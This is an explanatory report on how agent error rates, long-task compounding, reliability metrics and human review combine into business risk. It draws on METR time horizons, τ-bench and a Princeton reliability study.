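# Error Rates and Human Oversight of Autonomous AI Agents in High-Stakes Business Tasks

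## Why a high success rate can still mean high risk

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with software tools, such as running code, changing a database, sending an email or placing an order. Businesses already use agents to write software, answer customers and run office workflows. The usual measure of an agent's fitness for such work is its success rate, the share of tasks it completes correctly. The error rate is the remainder, so an agent with a 99% success rate gets one task in a hundred wrong.

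To judge whether a 99% success rate is good enough, a firm also needs to know how many actions the agent takes, how often a person or safeguard stops a mistake in time, and how much damage a mistake does when nothing stops it.

### Terms

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, instead describes agents by their common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. A step is one action or decision within a task.

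Severity is how much harm one error does if nothing stops it. An action is irreversible if its effects can't be undone, or can be undone only with great expense or effort. Severity and irreversibility often go together, but they are separate. A typo in an email to a customer is permanent but trivial, while a bad software release may do serious damage even if it is withdrawn within ten minutes.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through the company's public programming interface were irreversible. The estimate covers only one provider, relies on classifications by Anthropic's own model, Claude, and may include simulated actions. Even at that rate, an agent that took 250,000 actions a year would take 2,000 irreversible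 ones.

### Assisting and acting alone

Human oversight is any arrangement in which people watch, approve, correct or stop what an agent does. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts alone while a person monitors it and can step in. IMDA distinguishes four levels of oversight: a person reviews every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or just observes and may audit the work afterwards.

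Suppose a customer asks for a refund that company policy does not allow, and an AI assistant drafts a reply granting it. An employee reads the draft, spots the mistake and rewrites it, which takes a minute. If an agent with the same underlying model sends the reply and issues the payment itself, the error rate is the same, but the customer has the money and a written promise.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's output, from automation, where that output is the final action and unreliability leads directly to failures. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They also attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to human review.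 This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

The same division appears in what an agent is allowed to do with a firm's records. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two tax agents. One reads financial statements and estimates last quarter's revenue, so a mistake leaves the firm with a wrong estimate. The other reconciles discrepancies, changes the accounts and files the official return. Its mistakes end up in a legally binding document, and the firm may face penalties before anyone notices them.

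The value of human oversight depends on whether the person can stop an error before it takes effect, and how often they do. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later action, and that someone who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action, they argue, the person is notified of the action but has no control over it.

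### Expected loss over a year

The share of errors that a check, human or automatic, stops before they take effect is the catch rate. With it, the pieces fit into one identity:

**expected yearly loss = N × e × (1 − d) × L**

N is the number of actions a year, e the error rate per action, d the catch rate and L the average loss per uncaught error. An action is one finished piece of work, such as a message sent or an order placed. When an action takes many steps, the chance of an error grows with each step. The residual error rate, e × (1 − d), is the share of actions that are wrong and get past every check. Later sections examine e through long tasks and repeated testing, L through the cost of mistakes in trading, communications and code, d through human checking and automatic limits, and N through the choice of which actions a person must review.

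Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive the nearest published equivalent. Their expected loss per decision is the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the expected severity of the harm. The middle factor corresponds to 1 − d. They show that it equals the probability that the system executes a failed output, provided that executing a failed output always causes harm and that harm cannot occur otherwise. This is useful because a firm can measure how often its controls stop a bad output far more easily than it can measure "risk".

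They illustrate the formula with stylised figures for a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month. The model fails on 3% of applications, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures go through unchecked, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85% and only 15% go through, the expected loss falls to $225,000, even though the model is no more accurate. After review costs of $100,000 a month, the lender saves a net $950,000 a month.

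The formula assumes that the error rate does not depend on how much the firm automates, which may not hold. Srivastava and Sah argue that more automation could lower the error rate, because a firm may test a system harder before letting it act alone, or raise it, because a system that handles more cases will meet more unusual ones. They have no data on which effect is larger and leave empirical validation to future work. The formula is valid as an identity, but the values that go into it must come from elsewhere.

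### The arithmetic of volume

The figures in this example and the ones that follow are illustrative. An agent that handles 1,000 actions a day for 250 working days a year handles 250,000 actions. At a 99% success rate, it makes 2,500 errors. If one error in 1,000 is severe and none are caught, the firm should expect 2.5 severe errors a year.

Each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a severe error, so the probability that the firm gets through a year of 250,000 actions without one is (1 − 0.00001)^250,000, or about 8%. The firm therefore has about a 92% chance of at least one severe error that year. Cutting the error rate tenfold, which raises the success rate to 99.9%, still leaves about a 22% chance.

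| Success rate | Errors a year | Expected severe errors | Chance of at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12,500 | 12.5 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 2,500 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 250 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 99.99% | 25 | 0.025 | 2.5% |

The agent would need a success rate of about 99.996% to bring the chance down to 1% through accuracy alone. If a check caught 90% of each kind of error, an agent with a 99% success rate would be as risky as an unchecked agent with a 99.9% success rate.

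A trial run can also mislead because it includes too few actions. In a month-long pilot of 20,000 actions, the agent with 99% success has only an 18% chance of making a severe error. About four in five firms would finish the pilot without seeing one, and might reasonably conclude that the agent does not make them. Zhu and Cai similarly note that one completed demonstration is evidence that a task is feasible, but provides little information about rare, large failures.

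The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but agents' errors often will not be. An agent that misreads a refund policy may repeat the mistake all afternoon, and as Srivastava and Sah note, an agent's failures can compound over several actions before anyone detects them. Clustering changes when errors occur but not their expected number. If the 2.5 severe errors a year came in batches of ten, the firm would face a batch about once every four years. Its chance of having at least one severe error in a given year would fall from 92% to 22%, but any year with one would have at least ten.

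### Why the average hides the worst case

The identity yields an expected loss, which is an average over many possible years. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to treating such an average as the risk itself, because the common formula "probability times consequence" treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. Sorting the scenarios by damage gives a curve that shows the probability of losing at least any given amount.

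If a routine error in this example costs $20 to repair and a severe one costs $4 million, the average loss per uncaught error, L, is about $4,020, although no single error costs that amount. At 99.9% success and with no checks, the expected yearly loss is about $1 million, but the firm loses around $5,000 in 78% of years and $4 million or more in the other 22%. At 99% success, the expected loss is about $10 million, with a 46% chance of three or more severe errors and an 11% chance of five or more, which would cost at least $20 million.

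An average catch rate can mislead in the same way, because a rate measured on routine errors is no evidence of how well a reviewer catches severe ones. If the agent has a 99% success rate and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors, but the caught errors are all routine, the number of uncaught errors falls from 2,500 to 250. The 2.5 severe errors all remain, so L rises almost tenfold and the expected yearly loss falls by less than half of one per cent. The identity still holds, but only if the firm recalculates L for the uncaught errors.

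Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how much harm their errors cause. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents, each with 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other permanently deletes shared documents and overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild.

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by multiplying the frequency of rule violations by their average severity. They attribute this approach to Kaplan and Garrick, who warned against reducing risk to that product. Rabanser and colleagues partly address the problem by keeping safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophe the other 1%. Older industries set separate targets for the worst outcomes. The US Federal Aviation Administration,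 which the paper cites, aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

The worst case matters most to a firm when the firm could not survive it. Suppose the earlier agent, with 99.9% success and no checks, saves a firm $1.5 million a year in wages. After an expected loss of $1 million a year from errors, the firm gains $500,000 a year on average. But the firm has $2 million in reserves, and its owners withdraw the savings at the end of each year. A single severe error costs more than the reserves and a full year's savings combined, so the firm has a 22% chance of failing within a year and a 53% chance of failing within three. A hundred identical firms could have a combined expected gain of about $50 million in the first year while about 22 of them failed, and the gains of the other 78 would not help those 22.

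A rule that minimises expected cost does not account for this. Srivastava and Sah propose choosing the level of automation that minimises the sum of running costs, oversight costs and expected loss. If the only alternative were to keep the staff, the firm would automate under that rule. Ang and colleagues come closer to how a cautious manager reasons. They argue that the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes, while losses come abruptly and are hard to reverse, so people who evaluate it look at worst cases. They attribute this partly to people weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, but the firm with $2 million in reserves would have reason to refuse even without that bias. They also go too far in claiming that higher average reliability does not affect adoption while catastrophe remains plausible. Cutting the chance of a severe error from 92% to 2.5% could well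 change a firm's decision, especially if it could absorb the loss.

Firms ordinarily use insurance to turn a rare, ruinous loss into a regular bill, which works because an insurer that covers many firms pays out close to the average. But insurance covers only part of the loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for pricing such policies, subtracts a deductible, applies a policy limit and discounts for uncertainty about whether the agent caused the damage. If the limit were $250,000, the firm in the example would still have to pay $3.75 million, more than its reserves and a full year's savings combined ($3.5 million), and would still fail. The proposal also shows how little data insurers have. It checks its severity estimates against 31 public loss events, none of them an insurance claim over an AI agent, and does not use them to estimate how often such losses occur.

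## How errors add up over long tasks

The error rate in the expected-loss formula applies to a whole task, which usually takes an agent many steps. A mistake at any step can spoil the result, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right may get far fewer than 99% of its tasks right.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has n steps, every step must be right, and each step has the same chance p of being right regardless of what came before. The chance that the first two steps are both right is p × p, the chance for three is p × p × p, and for the whole task:

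**task success = p^n**

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 0% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

In the earlier example, an agent with a 99% success rate got 2,500 of its 250,000 actions wrong each year. If the 99% applied to single steps instead, and each action took 20 steps, the agent would get about 45,500 actions wrong each year.

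The formula also gives the success rate each step needs. An agent needs about 99.99% success per step to complete 99% of its 100-step tasks. As a rule of thumb, a firm can divide the error rate it will accept for the whole task by the number of steps. In this example, dividing 1% by 100 steps gives an acceptable error rate of 0.01% per step.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at a Google event in March 2025 that if a model has a 1% error rate and plans over 5,000 steps, "that 1% compounds like compound interest", according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*. He added that the chance of a correct answer is by then random. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, the chance is far lower, since 0.99^5,000 is effectively zero. *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro,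 2025) describes a survey of more than 40 customers, nearly half of whom named reliability as an issue, though the survey does not show that compounding was the cause.

Small gains in step success can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show that if each step succeeds with probability p, task success falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising step success from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task that an agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. Progress can therefore appear to be slowing on tests made up of short tasks while the length of task an agent can handle is growing fast.

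### Harmless steps, uneven tasks and repairs

Real tasks rarely meet the formula's conditions. For example, some steps don't affect the outcome. If only 30 of 100 steps can make the task fail, an agent with 99% success per step completes 74% of its tasks, compared with 37% if all 100 steps must succeed.

Errors also cluster in some tasks. For example, an agent might make no errors on the half of its tasks that are familiar and get 98% of steps right on the rest. Its average step success rate would be 99%, but it would complete 57% of its 100-step tasks (all of the familiar ones and 13% of the others). When reliability varies between tasks, p^n calculated from the average underestimates the overall completion rate and overestimates the rate for hard tasks.

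An agent may also notice a mistake and repair it. If 1% of steps fail but the agent repairs 90% of those failures, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, and the agent completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. Recovery seems to be part of why agents have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

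An agent can recover from an error only if it notices the error while it can still undo the effects. A coding agent can fix a program after a failed test and rerun the test. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier may get no error message, and noticing later does not bring the money back. With the figures above, one irreversible step adds as much risk as ten repairable ones.

### When earlier errors cause later ones

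The formula also assumes that the success rate per step stays constant throughout the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that planning and knowledge should not matter. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but they became less accurate as they went on. Within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its attempts. A model that was right about 95% of the time on every turn would have a similar result.

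To find out why, the researchers changed the record of earlier turns that the model could see, inserting wrong answers at a rate they chose. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context, the text it works from, contains its own past mistakes. Larger models handled long error-free records better, but they still became less accurate when the record contained many errors.

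Self-conditioning affects the success rate when the agent can recover from errors. It makes no difference on a task that allows no mistakes, because the first error has already failed the task. If the agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors began to err on 5% of steps after its first mistake, even a repaired one, its success rate over 100 steps would fall from about 90% to about 80%. These figures are illustrative, since the experiment did not measure how repaired errors affect later steps.

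Sinha and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that did not reason first, but a business agent often needs those turns to know what a customer has already agreed to. Telling the non-reasoning models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, and taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

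Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. The large models that answered directly could do at most six, while GPT-5 could do 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432. If the p^n formula held, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 additions. However, adding numbers from a list is much easier than settling an insurance claim. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks. They also report self-conditioning in three agent tests that were more realistic.

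### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count in practice, because one agent may settle a complaint in five steps and another in 50. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

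Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

**S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)**

S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T50 is the 50% horizon, or half-life. This formula is p^n with minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks completes a quarter of its two-day tasks.

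The horizon for any other success rate q is T50 × ln(q)/ln(0.5), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/693 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, would have a horizon of about 5.2 hours at 80%, 14 minutes at 99% and 83 seconds at 99.9%. At the reliability many businesses want, it could therefore handle only short tasks.

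Ord saw the model's good fit to METR's data as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He did not claim that the failure rate was exactly constant, or that the model would hold for other kinds of work.

### How well the model fits

Even in the first data, the 80% horizon was slightly shorter than the model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI system METR had measured, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is about a quarter of the 50% horizon rather than the predicted third. Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error.

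The gap is wider for a later model. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Ord's half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, but METR's curve clearly falls faster on short tasks than Ord's.

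In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a re-analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k). If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, success falls faster at first and more slowly later. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people. An agent with a k below 1 does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon (T50), but worse on shorter ones, which are the tasks a cautious firm would give it.

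METR uses a log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls. The table shows what each curve implies for Mythos Preview if its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours. The half-life curve uses only that figure, while the other two also pass through the 80% horizon. The values at 99% and 99.9% are extrapolations.

| Success rate | Half-life | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
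| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |

On a one-hour task, the half-life curve implies a failure rate of about 4%, and the other two imply 9% to 10%. The choice of curve can matter even more for 99% horizons. In Ord's comparison of curves fitted to METR's data, the Weibull estimate was one-twentieth of the log-logistic one, although the log-logistic curve fitted only slightly better. He concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

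### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord interprets a k below 1 as a sign that the failure rate declines during a task. If he is right, a firm could supervise an agent closely at the start of a long job and less closely later. But k can also be below 1 when the failure rate doesn't decline during any individual task.

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent then completes about 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, doubling the length would cut success from 45% to 20%. The failure rate within each task is constant, but overall success declines more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. METR's results suggest such a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded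 on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help show this. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally hard two-hour task, so the chance that both succeed should equal the chance that the two-hour run succeeds. If the risk is concentrated at the start, the chance that both succeed should be lower, because two runs go through the risky start twice.

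None of Zhao's main tests found clear evidence that pairs did worse. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, pairs did better, which points to a failure rate that rises during a task. That result is weaker in the newer data and disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. It also depends on assumptions about how METR chose and repeated its runs. Another possible explanation is that difficulty grows faster than task length, and METR's data cannot rule this out because no task appears at several lengths. Firms currently have no good evidence that an agent becomes safer to leave alone once it is well into a job.

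### Why 16 hours is a limit

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task collection it used for Mythos Preview. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the range of the original collection as one second to 16 hours of human work. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. Few harder tasks remain near the top of the range, so a handful of results or the shape of the fitted curve can shift the estimate a great deal. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound, and the table above makes the results look more precise than they are by treating it as an exact value.

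*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 with new evidence on public models. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve rapidly on some capabilities but were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

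### From software tasks to business work

METR's main collection consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The horizons are therefore useful evidence about well-specified programming work and about whether newer models can handle longer tasks than older ones.

Much business work is messier than software tests. A claims handler, for example, has to interpret a vague letter, remember what a colleague promised last month and decide when to ask a manager. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. It also found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude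 across all economically valuable work. A firm therefore can't assume that a 16-hour horizon in software applies to its accounts department.

METR's human completion times may overstate how long a task would take an experienced employee. Its testers are skilled, but they start each task with little background, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who knows the firm's systems may finish a two-hour METR task much sooner.

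Like any success rate, the horizon also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from disastrous ones, so a firm can't use it to estimate losses without separate data on how often each kind occurs.

### Will longer horizons solve the problem?

There is a serious case that they will. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Progress may even be speeding up. In November 2026 METR reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

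High reliability would then follow after a delay. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated this delay at around four years, assuming that horizons double every seven months. If they double every 131 days, the delay would be a little over two years.

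How long a firm would have to wait depends heavily on the curve. Starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, an agent would reach 99% success on one-hour tasks after about nine months under the half-life model, but after about 21 months under the Weibull curve in the table. The wait is longer under the Weibull curve because each doubling of the horizon cuts the error rate on short tasks by only about 38%, compared with 50% under the half-life model. Both estimates assume that the doubling time and the shape of the curve stay the same.

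The pace at which AI time horizons grow is hard to project. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes a human. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

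Time horizons may also grow more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover one company over a few months, and they are evidence against extending the chart to real work, not against METR's measurements.

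If time horizons keep growing quickly, firms may respond by giving agents longer tasks. Under the half-life model, an agent with 99% success on 14-minute tasks would have 99% success on 28-minute tasks after its time horizon doubled. A firm that kept its tasks the same length would have about half as many errors, but if it switched to 28-minute tasks, one in a hundred would still fail and each failure would spoil twice as much work.

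## What repeated testing shows about current agents

Most tests run an agent once on each task and report the share of tasks it completed. That share doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same tasks again, so researchers run each task several times to find out.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at the same task. Pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

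**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

**pass^k = p^k**

A test reports the average of these values over all its tasks.

Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while agent B always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a 90% average success rate, but if agent A's attempts are independent, it would solve only about 43% of tasks on all eight of eight attempts, compared with 90% for agent B.

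| Agent | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% chance on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| B: always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A manager can plan around agent B's failures. If it always fails on group bookings, for example, staff can handle those and leave the rest to the agent. Agent A might fail on any booking, so the manager can't divide the work this way.

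Pass@k is a sensible measure when an easy check can pick out a good attempt. A coding agent can write eight versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. But a firm can't send a customer eight replies and keep the best one. If eight customers bring the same problem, pass^8 is the chance that all of them get the right answer.

The success rate alone is a poor predictor of pass^k. For a given success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and highest when it either always or never solves each task. An agent with a 50% success rate could therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.4% to 50%.

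*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure agents' reliability. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. The benchmark simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the company's policy while using tools to read and change a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Even leading agents of the time, such as one based on GPT-4o, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 for the shop was below 25%.

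### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University extended this approach to 12 measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from the second, τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

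The researchers' protocol requires five runs of each task. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Results still varied between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in the computation and changes in server load.

They group their measures under four headings. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. One of its three equally weighted components is outcome consistency:

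**outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²**

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task scores 1 if the agent solves it in every run or in none, and 0 if it solves it in half of them. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. Of the other two components, one compares the types and order of the agent's actions across runs, and the other compares the time and money it used. An agent might use 1,000 tokens (units of text) on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same task, which makes its costs hard to budget.

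Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, and reworded instructions without changing their meaning.

Predictability is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches the actual success rate. They group tasks by stated confidence and compare the two figures in each group:

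**calibration = 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate**

If an agent's stated confidence for a group of tasks is 90% but it solves only 55% of them, the gap is 0.35. Larger groups count for more when the gaps are averaged.

Discrimination is how well an agent's stated confidence separates the tasks it got right from those it got wrong. It is measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence can't be used to tell which results are wrong.

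The predictability score combines both qualities in one number, called a Brier score. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of violation frequency and severity described earlier:

**safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity)**

Low-severity violations score 0.25, medium-severity ones 0.5 and high-severity ones 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

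### Small gains in consistency

Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose sharply while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended questions leave more ways to fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, has a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

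Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, still listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or for later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the trend may have changed since May.

The table shows seven of the models on the 26 τ-bench tasks. The scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and *Provider* page for Google. The number of tasks with mixed results is calculated from the consistency scores.

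| Model | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
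| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The protocol calls for five runs of each task, but these scores are consistent with three. Every success rate in the table is a multiple of 1/78, as expected from 26 tasks run three times each. Five runs of each task would give multiples of 1/130, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate also fits that pattern. The consistency scores also match three runs exactly.

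On that reading, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 of 78 runs. It solved 18 or 19 tasks every time, had mixed results on five and never solved the other two or three. Its pass^3 is therefore about 70% and its pass@3 about 90%. If its 79.5% success rate applied equally to every task, its pass^3 would be only 50%. GPT-5.5 looks more like agent B than agent A, but three runs are too few to be sure, because an agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it in all three.

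GPT-5.2 solved only 12 or 13 tasks every time, about six fewer than GPT-5.5. Yet outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, because an agent that always fails also gets a perfect score on this measure. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least successful agent solves 12.9% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 79.2%. New agents can therefore fail much less often than old ones even when their reliability scores are only slightly higher. For a firm choosing an agent, pass^k is more useful because it counts only tasks that the agent solves every time.

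Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Agents also tended to choose similar types of action in each run, but in a different order. This matters more to an auditor than to the customer, because the auditor has to follow a different sequence of records each time.

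Surprisingly, most agents handled failed tools and changed data formats well in robustness tests, but many were sensitive to how requests were worded. Customers may ask for the same flight on "Friday morning" or "Friday AM", and a firm cannot control which phrase they use. A trial in which staff write all the requests in the same style could miss this weakness.

### Calibration is better, discrimination is uneven

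Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.57 there, compared with 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

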